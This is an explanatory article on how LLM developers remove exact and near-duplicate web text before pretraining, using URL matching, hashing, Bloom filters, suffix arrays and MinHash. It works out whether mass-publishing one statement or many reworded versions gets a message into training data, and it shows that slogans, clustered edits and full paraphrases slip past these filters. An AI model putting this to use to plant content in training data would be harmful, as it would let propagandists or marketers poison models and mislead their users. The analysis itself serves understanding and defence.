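# Near-duplicate removal and the limited payoff of publishing the same text many times

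## How web pages become training text, and why copies matter

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, start with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, which contains a great deal of repetition. Newspapers reprint agency stories, mirror sites copy other sites whole, and shops use one template for a thousand product names. Developers therefore deduplicate the collection before pretraining, which means they find repeated text and remove all or most of the repeats.

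According to a common argument, someone who wants models to absorb a particular message gains little by putting one text on thousands of websites, because developers discard nearly all the copies. By the same argument, publishing thousands of different texts with that message gains much more. The argument is partly about data processing and partly about how models learn, and both parts depend on how a web page gets into a model.

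### From page to token

Few developers fully describe how they turn web pages into training text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, call the methods "closely guarded trade secrets". The most complete recent account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its models along with the data and code for every stage. The larger model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the paper's figures are best read as one well-documented case.

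A page can become training text once a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, saves a copy. Olmo 3 relies for this on Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases a new crawl snapshot, one dated collection of pages, roughly every month. The snapshot for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Each snapshot is a sample of the web, and most of its pages come from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat (2026), in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, counted 2.10 billion pages, of which roughly three quarters came from such addresses and only 479 million from new ones. In August the share from previously visited addresses was about two thirds, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A page that stays online can therefore appear in many snapshots without anyone republishing it.

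Some companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic (2026) gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the collection period for Claude Opus 5, and a crawler could have collected the same page repeatedly in that time.

The crawler saves mostly code, menus, advertising and cookie notices, with the article somewhere in the middle. An extraction program tries to pull out the article alone. The choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. Penedo and colleagues compared otherwise identical models and got better test results with text they had extracted themselves than with the text files Common Crawl supplies. Scraps of header and footer often remain after extraction, so two sites that carry the same statement can yield documents that differ slightly at the beginning and end.

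The next step is filtering. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, the last from the end of 2024. They dropped pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. This removed 84.6% of the collection and left about 38.8 billion documents. They did this before looking for copies, so a statement on spam-like sites may already have been removed, whatever its wording.

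Deduplication then cut the collection by another 75%, to 9.7 billion documents. Most of the cut came from the simplest step, removing documents with exactly the same text, which made up 67% of the pool. The next pass looked for near-duplicates, which share most of their word sequences without being identical, and the last looked for long passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. The software groups near-duplicates that it judges to be copies of one another into a duplicate cluster, and the developer usually keeps one document from each cluster. Ettinger and colleagues kept the one with the latest crawl date.

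Some surviving documents never reach the model, and others reach it more than once. The Olmo team sorted the web text into 24 topics, used a small classifier to divide each topic into 20 quality tiers, and took more from some tiers than from others. In the team's published example curve, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Deliberately repeating documents in this way is called upsampling. The final mixture came to 5.93 trillion tokens. About three quarters of them came from 3.15 billion distinct web documents, roughly one for every 80 documents at the start.

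Ettinger and colleagues remove duplicates and then repeat some documents deliberately, because they consider the number of copies on the web a weak sign of quality and would rather choose for themselves what to repeat. In a pipeline like theirs, how often a text appears in training depends much more on the developer's quality score than on the number of sites that carried it.

Shorter stages follow pretraining. Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it synthetic, including Wikipedia passages that another model had turned into questions and answers. A further stage on long documents produced the base model, which continues any text it is given but does not yet behave as an assistant. To turn it into an assistant, the team trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards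 the model for good results. The effect of a web text in pretraining has to last through all these stages before a user could notice it, so a finding about a base model is only indirect evidence about the assistant people use.

Newer pipelines look broadly alike. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extracting text, filtering it by address and language, removing near-duplicates and scoring what remains with quality models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its cleaning methods but gives little further detail. It is reasonably safe to assume that developers of closed models deduplicate their training data, but it is hard to know how strictly they do so.

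### Why developers remove repetition

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten collections then in use and found that about half the documents in two of them, the text corpus RedPajama and the image-caption corpus LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made the first full case for removing duplicates. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations more than 60,000 times in C4, a web corpus whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. They also found news collections that contained the same agency story from several sites, identical except for the opening dateline.

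One reason to remove duplicates is that training on them takes up computing time. Ettinger and colleagues needed 56 days to produce their 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 of those days, most of that time on 1,024 specialised processors. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication shrank their collections by up to 19%, and that models trained on the smaller versions predicted unseen text as well as before, and sometimes better. Some repetition can still help, but Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit fell rapidly after a handful of passes through the same text.

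Copies also affect verbatim memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word when given its beginning. Lee and colleagues also looked for copying without any prompt. They had 1.5-billion-parameter models generate 100,000 samples each and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token run found exactly in the training data. After one pass over the training data, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original corpus and below 0.2% for those trained on either deduplicated version. Much of the copied text looked harmless to them, but they note that a model that reproduces its training data may reveal somebody's personal details.

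The last reason is that test questions get into the training data, so a good score may reflect recall. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's held-out examples had a near-copy in the training portion, as did 14.4% of those in RealNews, a news corpus. Five years later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models by giving them a few solved questions from a benchmark (a standard test) and letting them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their official solutions, none of which had been in its input. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so developers' practices evidently vary a good deal.

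Reworded test questions are harder to screen out, which matters for the argument about varied texts. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, another programming test, and for about 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The Olmo team had screened for test questions, but no single standard screening method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of these matches. Screening closely resembles deduplication, but it compares training text with a short list of known questions, while deduplication compares billions of documents with one another.

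Developers also disagree about whether to remove copies across all snapshots or only within each one. Penedo and colleagues expected removing them across all snapshots to work best, but deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same preference, on the grounds that pages that recur across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts. The Olmo team removed exact copies across the whole collection. If a text stays unchanged on the web for two years, one copy could survive when copies are removed across all snapshots, and a couple of dozen when they are removed only within each one.

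### One statement on 10,000 pages

Suppose an organisation publishes a 600-word statement on 10,000 pages, each on a different site, and Common Crawl captures every page in each of 20 snapshots. The archive would hold 200,000 captures of the statement. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words, one copy is about 800 tokens long and all the captures total 160 million. If every capture went into a training mixture the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about one token in 37,000, compared with about one in seven billion for a single copy.

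The case has three versions:

- **Identical text.** All 10,000 pages carry the same 600 words.
- **Lightly edited text.** Each page changes a few words, such as the name of a town or the opening line.
- **Separate texts.** The pages carry 10,000 separately worded pieces with one message. Some may be paraphrases, which keep the content, order and genre and change the words. Others may be auxiliary views, which recast the content in another genre or framing, for example as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a question with its answer.

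A statement that nobody edits would probably appear in fewer than the 20 snapshots assumed here. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler visits pages less and less often when they rarely change.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to this case, the common argument runs as follows:

1. Developers detect the copies of a mass-published text and collapse them to one or a few.
2. What remains teaches a model little more than a single document would.
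3. Differently worded texts with the same message do not collapse in this way.
4. Varied wording teaches a model more than the same amount of repeated wording.

From these it follows that copying pays little and variation pays more.

Published pipelines and some arithmetic can show whether deduplication reduces copies to one and whether rewordings get past it. Measuring how much a model learns from either requires training experiments. A text can "teach" a model to recite a statement, to know the facts in it, or to lean towards its opinion, and repetition could work well for one of these and badly for another.

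The conclusion is also only comparative. Ten thousand separate texts might have more effect than one surviving copy and still have almost no effect among trillions of other tokens. And the argument assumes that the separate texts would pass the quality filters about as easily as the original, which hasty rewrites might not.

### Who has an interest in the answer

State propaganda networks are the best-known case. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the monitoring organisation NewsGuard warned in early 2025 that Russia's Pravda network was deliberately filling the web with Kremlin narratives for language models to use. Such text can reach a model's answers through its training data or through web search, and deduplicating the training data affects only the first route. Many assistants search the web while composing a reply, and the pages they find need not have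 been in the training data. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) concerns web search. On topics with little mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the answers counted. This result is serious, but it is little evidence of what either model absorbed in pretraining.

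Marketers want their products to come up when people ask an AI assistant for advice. Common Crawl's blog offers them a free guide to staying visible in the crawl, and an earlier post there argues that businesses need their content in AI training data.

A smaller group publishes text about AI, such as essays, stories and arguments about how an AI system should act, hoping that future models will train on it and behave accordingly. Search is of little use to these writers because they want to influence how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to look anything up. Their success depends almost entirely on what survives into the training data and what a model learns from it.

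## Exact matching of addresses, documents and passages

Two captures can match exactly by sharing a web address, having identical full text, or containing the same long passage in otherwise different documents. Testing for each kind of match gives very different results for the 600-word statement on 10,000 sites, with every page captured in 20 crawl snapshots.

### The same address

Address matching takes little compute because the software does not need the text. It groups captures by URL (the full web address) and keeps one from each group. Meta's Llama team ran this step over its whole web collection and kept the most recent version of each page (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In the example, this step cuts 200,000 captures to 10,000, one for each site. The result is the same whether the sites' texts are identical, lightly edited or written separately.

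Address matching also misses some copies within a single site, because one page can have several addresses. The makers of the news corpus RealNews had excluded repeated URLs, yet Lee and colleagues found that more than 90% of its pages from amp.nymag.com and dev.screenrant.com were near-duplicates. Both names look like alternative versions of a publication's main site. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) also provided a test that standardizes addresses before comparing them, which should catch some of these cases.

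Address matching seems to miss most repetition on the web. In the web corpus OSCAR, Elazar and colleagues found that about 1% of documents shared a URL with another document, while 38% had exactly the same text as another. For the image captions of LAION-2B-en, the figures were 7% and 54%. The gap would probably be narrower in a collection that pools dozens of snapshots. Still, *CulturaX* (2023), which describes a corpus in 167 languages, lists reposting and plagiarism among the causes of repetition in cleaned web data, and combines address matching with a search for near-duplicates.

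### The same document

Developers find identical documents by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string, which is 128 bits for the common function MD5. Identical texts always produce the same string, and different texts almost never do. Elazar and colleagues hashed every document in ten corpora this way, then repeated the analysis with a new random seed. None of the more than 7 billion hashes had a different count the second time, so accidental matches are probably not a practical concern.

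They count a document as a duplicate if any other document in the corpus has the same text. Their percentages therefore include the copy that a developer would keep, and deduplication would remove a smaller share than that. The last column below is derived from their counts.

| Corpus | Documents with an identical twin | Share of corpus | Distinct texts among them | Share removed if one copy of each stays |
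|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 1.25 billion | 54% | 342 million | 39% |
| The Pile | 139 million | 66% | 65 million | 35% |
| OSCAR | 165 million | 38% | 20 million | 34% |
| RedPajama | 460 million | 49% | 219 million | 26% |
| C4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The Pile's figure is high because its makers deliberately repeated sources they considered good. The most frequent document in OSCAR, a notice telling visitors to register before they log in, appears 1.79 million times. C4's figures are zero because its makers had already removed exact copies. But Elazar and colleagues still found clusters of C4 pages generated from a template, such as entries on a reverse phone lookup site, each with its own number. A count of exact duplicates is therefore a poor measure of how repetitive a corpus is, even when the count is zero.

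Changing one character in a text produces an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes cannot detect texts that are almost the same. Some developers reduce this problem by standardizing the text before hashing. The pipeline for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) converts everything to lower case and collapses runs of spaces. It removed 13.8% of 1.37 million documents, with rates from 17.3% in one web collection to 0.2% in Wikipedia. These changes do not remove differences in punctuation. Lee and colleagues show two copies of a sentence about California that differ by a comma as well as in spacing.

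In another compromise, RealNews's creators hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, which ignores any differences further down. This can miss copies because republished news often differs at the top. One copy of a Reuters report on motorcycles in Southeast Asia opened with the dateline, and another opened with a photo caption. The method can also treat two different articles with the same opening as one.

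Hashing reduces the 10,000 identical statements to one document if the extraction program outputs only the statement, but leaves at least 10,000 if the program also includes each site's name or menu. It keeps all the lightly edited and separately written texts, removing only repeated captures of the same unchanged page.

Despite this weakness, hashing remains a common first step because it is fast and removes many duplicates. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) begins with it and leaves near-duplicates to slower methods. Hashing also removed most of the documents that deduplication cut from Olmo 3's data, many of which were probably repeated captures of unchanged pages.

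### Bloom filters

A list of hashes grows with the corpus. MD5 hashes for the 38.8 billion documents that passed Olmo 3's filters would take up about 620 gigabytes. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, needs much less space but makes occasional mistakes.

The filter is a row of *m* bits, all 0 at the start. For each document, the software computes *k* different hashes, each giving a position in the row. If any of the bits at those positions is still 0, the document is new, so the software keeps it and sets all *k* bits to 1. If all of them are already 1, the software treats the document as a repeat and drops it.

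A true repeat always finds its bits set, so the filter never misses one. However, a new document may happen to land on bits that other documents have set. After *n* documents the software has set bits *kn* times, and each time it missed a given bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*. That bit is therefore still 0 with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), which is close to e^(−*kn*/*m*). A new document looks like a repeat only if all *k* of its bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is approximately

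p ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits per document and seven hashes, the error rate is 0.8% once the filter is full, and the row of bits for 38.8 billion documents takes up 49 gigabytes. Doubling both the bits and the hashes lowers the rate to about one in 15,000. These errors don't depend on a text's content, so at the 0.8% rate, someone who had published 10,000 separately written texts would lose about 80 of them by accident.

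Bloom filters also work on parts of documents. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), the makers of the corpus Dolma used them for whole documents and for paragraphs. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, instead entered every run of 13 tokens into the filter. They treated a paragraph as a duplicate when enough of its runs were already in the filter, and dropped a document when enough of its paragraphs were duplicates. This method tolerates small edits, so it is not strictly a test for identical text.

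Gowtham and colleagues also trained one-billion-parameter models on data deduplicated in four ways. Average test scores ranged from 47.8% to 49.2%, and two variants of the Bloom filter had the lowest and highest scores. The variants differed only in whether the filter also recorded the new parts of documents it had rejected. Combinations of hashing with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share, scored in between. Because the models were small and the gaps narrow, the comparison gives little reason to prefer one tool over another.

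### The same passage

Lee and colleagues based their search for repeated passages on the observation that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copies the other or both quote a common source. Comparing every passage in a web corpus with every other would take too long, so they used a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in a text.

Suppose the corpus consists of two four-word documents, "police say road closed" and "locals say road closed". The software joins them into one text of eight words. Each position begins a stretch of text that runs to the end, and the software sorts these stretches alphabetically:

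| Position | Text from that position to the end | Words shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | closed | – |
| 4 | closed locals say road closed | 1 |
| 5 | locals say road closed | 0 |
| 1 | police say road closed locals say road closed | 0 |
| 7 | road closed | 0 |
| 3 | road closed locals say road closed | 2 |
| 6 | say road closed | 0 |
| 2 | say road closed locals say road closed | 3 |

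The suffix array is the left-hand column: 8, 4, 5, 1, 7, 3, 6, 2. Positions 6 and 2 are far apart in the text, but sorting puts them side by side because both begin with "say road closed". Comparing each row with the one above therefore finds every repeat in one pass. With a three-word minimum, the software would pick out "say road closed" and ignore the two shorter matches. Lee and colleagues did the same with C4's 350 gigabytes of text. Building the array took less than 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

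A repeated passage counts as copied only if it reaches a minimum length. To choose that length, Lee and colleagues measured how often runs of different lengths also appeared elsewhere in the same dataset. Runs of fewer than 10 tokens recur constantly, and the curve of frequency against length bends at about 10. They then read matches of 25 tokens, found no accidental ones, and doubled the length to 50 tokens to be safe. That is about 37 English words, or roughly two sentences.

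So the 50-token minimum is mostly a safety margin, since their own check would have supported a minimum of 25. The corpora RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400 use the 50-token minimum anyway. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum to 800 to avoid cutting too much from short texts. If that setting counts characters, 800 is perhaps 130 English words.

For the largest corpora, building one suffix array for the whole collection takes too many computing resources. Developers instead split the collection into shards and search each one separately, which misses copies that are in different shards. Ettinger and colleagues used 56 shards for Olmo 3.

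Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what this does in a pipeline that deletes a passage wherever it occurs more than once in a shard. Suppose *C* copies fall at random into *N* shards. A copy survives only if none of the other *C* − 1 copies landed in the same shard, so the expected number of survivors is

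*C* × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1)

With 56 shards, 10 copies of a passage leave about 8.5 survivors and 100 copies leave about 17. The number of survivors peaks at about 21, when there are about 55 copies. 500 copies leave practically none, and 10,000 leave none. Under this deletion rule, mass-publishing a text does not ensure that at least one copy gets through, although the common argument assumes it does.

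Many pipelines keep one copy. Lee and colleagues describe removing a shared passage from one of the two documents that contain it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of the Lee group's software that can search a whole corpus at once and optionally keep a single occurrence.

### What Lee and colleagues found in 2021

Lee and colleagues applied passage matching and a MinHash search for near-duplicates to four English datasets:

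| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 360 million web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 30 million single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 2.9 million Wikipedia pages | 0.39% | 2.76% |

RealNews has the highest figures because many news sites carry the same article. LM1B has a low passage figure because about 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens, which is too short to count as a match even when two entries are identical.

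Most of C4's near-duplicate clusters, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Much of this text appeared to be machine-generated, with only the place, product or date changing. C4's makers had removed repeated paragraphs by hashing them, but the sentence about wedding decorations, with its 61,036 copies, presumably survived because the paragraphs around it differed.

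In 77% of the C4 documents that the near-duplicate search removed, exact matching also found a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word elsewhere.

Deduplication cut copying about tenfold when the models wrote without a prompt. Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the prompt came from a document that had duplicates in the original corpus, 36% of the tokens generated by the model trained on that corpus were in passages copied from the training data. The share was 3.3% for the model trained after near-duplicate removal and 5.7% for the one trained after passage removal. When the prompt came from a document without duplicates, the share was 0.4% for the model trained on the original corpus. Deduplication removed most, but not all, of the extra copying, and Lee and colleagues suggested that stricter deduplication might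 be necessary.

These results come from small models and a corpus whose duplicates were largely advertising and templates, so they may not apply to other models or kinds of text. Wang and colleagues later questioned whether one copy is the right number to keep. Their method counts each repeated passage across the whole corpus, then keeps more copies of rare or short passages and fewer of common or long ones. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, this method produced models with the best overall scores among the settings they compared.

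### Repeated lines

Comparing whole lines is a simpler way to find repeated passages. Menu items and paragraphs in extracted web text are often on separate lines, so software can find repeats by hashing each line and counting matching hashes. According to the *Dolma* corpus paper (2024), Meta used a tool to find duplicated lines in the Common Crawl text for its first LLaMA models.

For Llama 3, Meta first removed duplicate addresses and near-duplicate documents. It then removed lines that appeared more than six times in each bucket of 30 million documents. Meta reported that a manual check showed this removed menus and cookie warnings, but also "frequent high-quality text". It kept the rule because it considerably improved the models' test results.

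The limit applies to each bucket, so what counts as common depends on the size of the collection. Suppose 10,000 otherwise different pages quote the same paragraph. In a collection of 3 billion documents, each of the 100 buckets would contain about 100 of these pages, and the rule, taken literally, would delete the paragraph from all of them. In a collection of 30 billion, each bucket would contain about ten, but some would have six or fewer by chance, and the copies in those buckets would remain. If the pages were placed at random, around 670 copies would survive.

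Other teams have had less success removing duplicate lines. Penedo and colleagues tried several rules that kept one copy of each line across the whole FineWeb corpus. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on the resulting data did worse than models trained on data with only the near-duplicates within each snapshot removed. Laurençon and colleagues used a narrower rule for pages from selected websites, deleting lines that appeared on more than 1% of a site's pages. This removes menus, but it would normally keep a statement that a large site publishes on a single page.

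Line matching also depends on where the line breaks fall. Li and colleagues found a string of month names from a drop-down menu that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, but only by searching for repeats of any length at any position.

Much repetition remains after developers remove near-duplicate documents. In one such corpus, Wang and colleagues found that lines appearing more than once made up 46% of the text, and sentences appearing more than once made up 57%. They replaced numbers such as dates and prices with placeholders before comparing, which raises these figures somewhat. The most frequent repeats were mainly menus, licence statements and advertisements, while the rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs, reposts and quotations.

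### Quotations, slogans and site templates

Suppose a journalist writes a critical article of 900 words and quotes 150 words of the mass-published statement in one block. The article has its own address and hash, so matching on either won't remove it. But the quotation is about 200 tokens long, so passage matching will find it. If the software keeps one copy of the passage, that copy may be in the article, in one of the 10,000 press releases or somewhere else. If it deletes every copy, the model trains on the journalist's rebuttal without the quoted claims.

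Lee and colleagues mention that passage matching may remove an attribution and leave the content without its source, because attributions often recur across documents. The fuzzy variant that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 is also meant to remove short unique fragments between deleted passages, so it could remove a critic's short comments between long quoted blocks.

The graded scheme of Wang and colleagues is less likely to delete quotations, but only if they are rare. It would probably keep a quotation from an obscure report. A quotation from a statement published on 10,000 sites would count as a very common passage, the kind the scheme deletes most heavily. Mass publication can therefore cause the statement's words to be deleted from its critics' articles too.

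A slogan of a dozen words is about 16 tokens long, far below the 50-token minimum. If 10,000 separately written articles each contain it in the middle of a paragraph, none of the address, document or passage tests will remove it. A line rule would catch it only where it stands on its own line. So the first premise of the common argument, that developers collapse the copies, holds for long texts but largely fails for slogans, names and stock phrases. These can reach the model about as often as the documents that contain them.

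The most common case in practice is probably one article inside many site templates. Different menus and footers give every page a different hash, so whole-document matching removes nothing. Passage matching easily finds the article, which is still one identical run of about 800 tokens. After the matches are removed, one full copy may remain, or none, along with thousands of stubs that contain only a site's header and footer. Laurençon and colleagues measured this sort of repetition in the longer documents of a version of OSCAR from which exact copies had already been removed. Repeated passages made up 21.67% of the data on average, ranging from 11% to 32%.

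Passage matching also works on lightly edited copies. If the name of a town and the opening line differ on each page, the rest of the statement still consists of long identical runs, and the software removes most of it, leaving the edited words and the text immediately around them. With 10,000 separately written texts, it finds only the sentences that the writers quoted from a common source.

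## Near-duplicate documents and how MinHash finds them

MinHash, the usual tool for finding near-duplicates, compares whole documents, whereas suffix arrays find passages that recur inside them. MinHash computes a short numerical signature for each document and uses the signatures to estimate how much wording two documents share. If they share enough, the developer discards one. An extra comma or a short leftover menu in one copy gives the two copies unrelated full-text hashes but barely changes the signature.

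Andrei Broder introduced the method in 1997 in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, which describes the mathematics and reports a test on 30 million pages from the search engine AltaVista.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

The software first removes differences that the developer wants to ignore, typically punctuation, capital letters and formatting. It then lists every run of a fixed number of consecutive words, called a shingle. With three-word shingles, "police say the road is closed" has four: "police say the", "say the road", "the road is" and "road is closed". For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles, so a 600-word text has 596 of them.

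Jaccard similarity, which Broder called resemblance, is the number of shingles two documents share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "locals say the road is closed" shares three shingles with the one above. The two sentences have five distinct shingles between them, so J is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical documents have a J of 1, and documents with no shingle in common have a J of 0.

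The result depends on the length of the shingles. Broder compared "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". If repeated shingles are counted once, J is 60% for single words, 50% for pairs and 43% for runs of three. Single words don't capture order, so a text and a scrambled version of it would count as the same. Long shingles preserve order but are sensitive to small edits, because changing one word alters every shingle that contains it, usually five if the shingles are five words long.

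### Why the smallest hash measures similarity

Storing and comparing full lists of shingles would take too much space and time for billions of documents. MinHash replaces each list with a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. The software hashes every shingle to an effectively random number, keeps only the lowest number in each document, and repeats this with other hash functions. Here are the two sentences about the road with five hash functions and made-up values:

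| Shingle | Sentence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 | Hash 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police say the | police | 71 | 8 | 59 | 93 | 44 |
| locals say the | locals | 38 | 64 | 76 | 15 | 52 |
| say the road | both | 12 | 47 | 88 | 62 | 85 |
| the road is | both | 90 | 33 | 21 | 70 | 67 |
| road is closed | both | 55 | 81 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| **Lowest, "police"** | | 12 | 8 | 21 | 29 | 19 |
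| **Lowest, "locals"** | | 12 | 33 | 21 | 15 | 19 |

The lowest values agree for three hash functions out of five, which happens to equal J. In general, they agree with probability J. Under a random numbering, every distinct shingle found in either document is equally likely to have the lowest number. If that shingle is in both documents, it is the lowest in each and the values agree; otherwise they differ. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles, which is the definition of J.

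The list of minima is the document's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of J. With *k* hash functions, the standard error of the estimate is

√(J(1 − J)/*k*)

*SomaliWeb v1* uses 64 hash functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 at a J of 0.5. Penedo and colleagues used 112. At a J of 0.8, their standard error would be just under 0.04, so most estimates would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. Broder's version used one random ordering and kept the lowest hundred or so values, but the same reasoning applies. He thought 100 values reasonable and 200 "more than enough".

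### Grouping the hashes into bands

Even with short signatures, large datasets contain too many pairs of documents to compare. Ettinger and colleagues had 12.7 billion documents left after removing exact copies from Olmo 3's data, which makes about 80 billion billion pairs. Developers avoid comparing every pair by splitting each signature into bands. FineWeb's 112 hashes, for example, form 14 bands of 8. The software sorts documents by the contents of each band, and two documents match if all eight hashes agree in at least one band.

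The chance of a match follows in three steps. One hash agrees with probability J, so all *r* hashes in a band agree with probability J^*r*. The band fails to match with probability 1 − J^*r*, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − J^*r*)^*b*. The chance that at least one band matches is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − J^*r*)^*b*

With FineWeb's settings, P is about 5% at a J of 0.5 and over 99.9% at 0.9. Penedo and colleagues describe the target as documents that are at least 75% similar, but the cutoff is gradual. A pair with a J of 0.75 has a 77% chance of matching, and a pair at 0.7 has a 56% chance.

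More hashes make the curve steeper. The corpus RefinedWeb used 9,000 hashes in 450 bands of 20. Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings in computing and storage from using only 112 were worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, uses 20 bands of 13 hashes and shingles of 24 characters. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 for Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, while *SomaliWeb v1* has 16 bands of 4 and three-word shingles. The formula gives these chances of a match:

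| Source of settings | Bands × hashes | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.75 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues (FineWeb) | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 450 × 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 76% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 20 × 13 | 0.2% | 18% | 38% | 68% | 99.7% |
| Kocur | 8 × 8 | 3% | 38% | 57% | 77% | 99% |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 × 4 | 64% | 99% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

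*Nemotron-CC-Math* gives its target similarity as 0.8, but its pipeline would miss about a third of pairs with exactly that similarity. The very high figures for *SomaliWeb v1* matter less than they seem to, because its pipeline uses bands only to pick candidate pairs and then checks each one.

### Lightly edited copies of the statement

Suppose each site replaces a share *p* of the words in the 600-word statement, at random places. A five-word shingle survives only if none of its words changes, so the surviving fraction is

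q = (1 − p)^5

If each text has *n* shingles, the edited copy and the original share *qn* of them and have 2*n* − *qn* distinct ones together. Dividing the first number by the second gives

J = q/(2 − q)

With FineWeb's 14 bands of 8, the results are:

| Words replaced | Shingles that survive | J with the original | Chance of matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (12 words) | 90% | 0.82 | 97% |
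| 5% (30 words) | 77% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10% (60 words) | 59% | 0.42 | 1% |

So fairly light editing can separate a copy from its original if the edits are spread throughout the text. The calculation assumes one-for-one replacements at independent places, no repeated shingles in the statement, and no template text around it. It also uses average survival rates, though real copies would vary.

Real edits are often clustered. Suppose a site replaces the 15-word opening line and changes the name of a town in five separate places. That is 20 words, or 3.3% of the text. If those changes were scattered at random, they would lower J to about 0.73 and the chance of a match to 69%. But replacing the opening line changes only 15 shingles, because its words are adjacent, and the town names change up to 25. J is then about 0.87, and the chance of a match is 99.7%. If every site fills in the same places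 with its own details, any two copies are as similar to each other as each is to the original. MinHash is therefore likely to catch most versions of a press release with local names filled in.

MinHash with these settings is very unlikely to match a full paraphrase to its original. Even changing one word in five at random lowers J to about 0.2 and the chance of a match to three in 100,000. A paraphrase that also changes sentence structure shares little more than names and stock phrases with the original, so finding it requires matching by meaning.

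### The effect of site templates

MinHash can also miss identical articles if there is too much other text around them. Suppose two sites carry the statement unchanged, and each page also has 600 words of its own menus, links and notices. Each document then has about 1,200 shingles. The two documents share about 600 shingles out of about 1,800 distinct ones, so J is about 0.33 and the chance of a match is only 0.2%.

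Whether MinHash matches two copies of an article depends largely on how much template text the extraction program leaves on each page. If it leaves 100 words, J rises to 0.75 and the chance of a match to 77%. With 30 words, J is about 0.91 and a match is almost certain. Penedo and colleagues extracted their own text to train better models, but cleaner extraction should also help MinHash recognize the same article on different sites.

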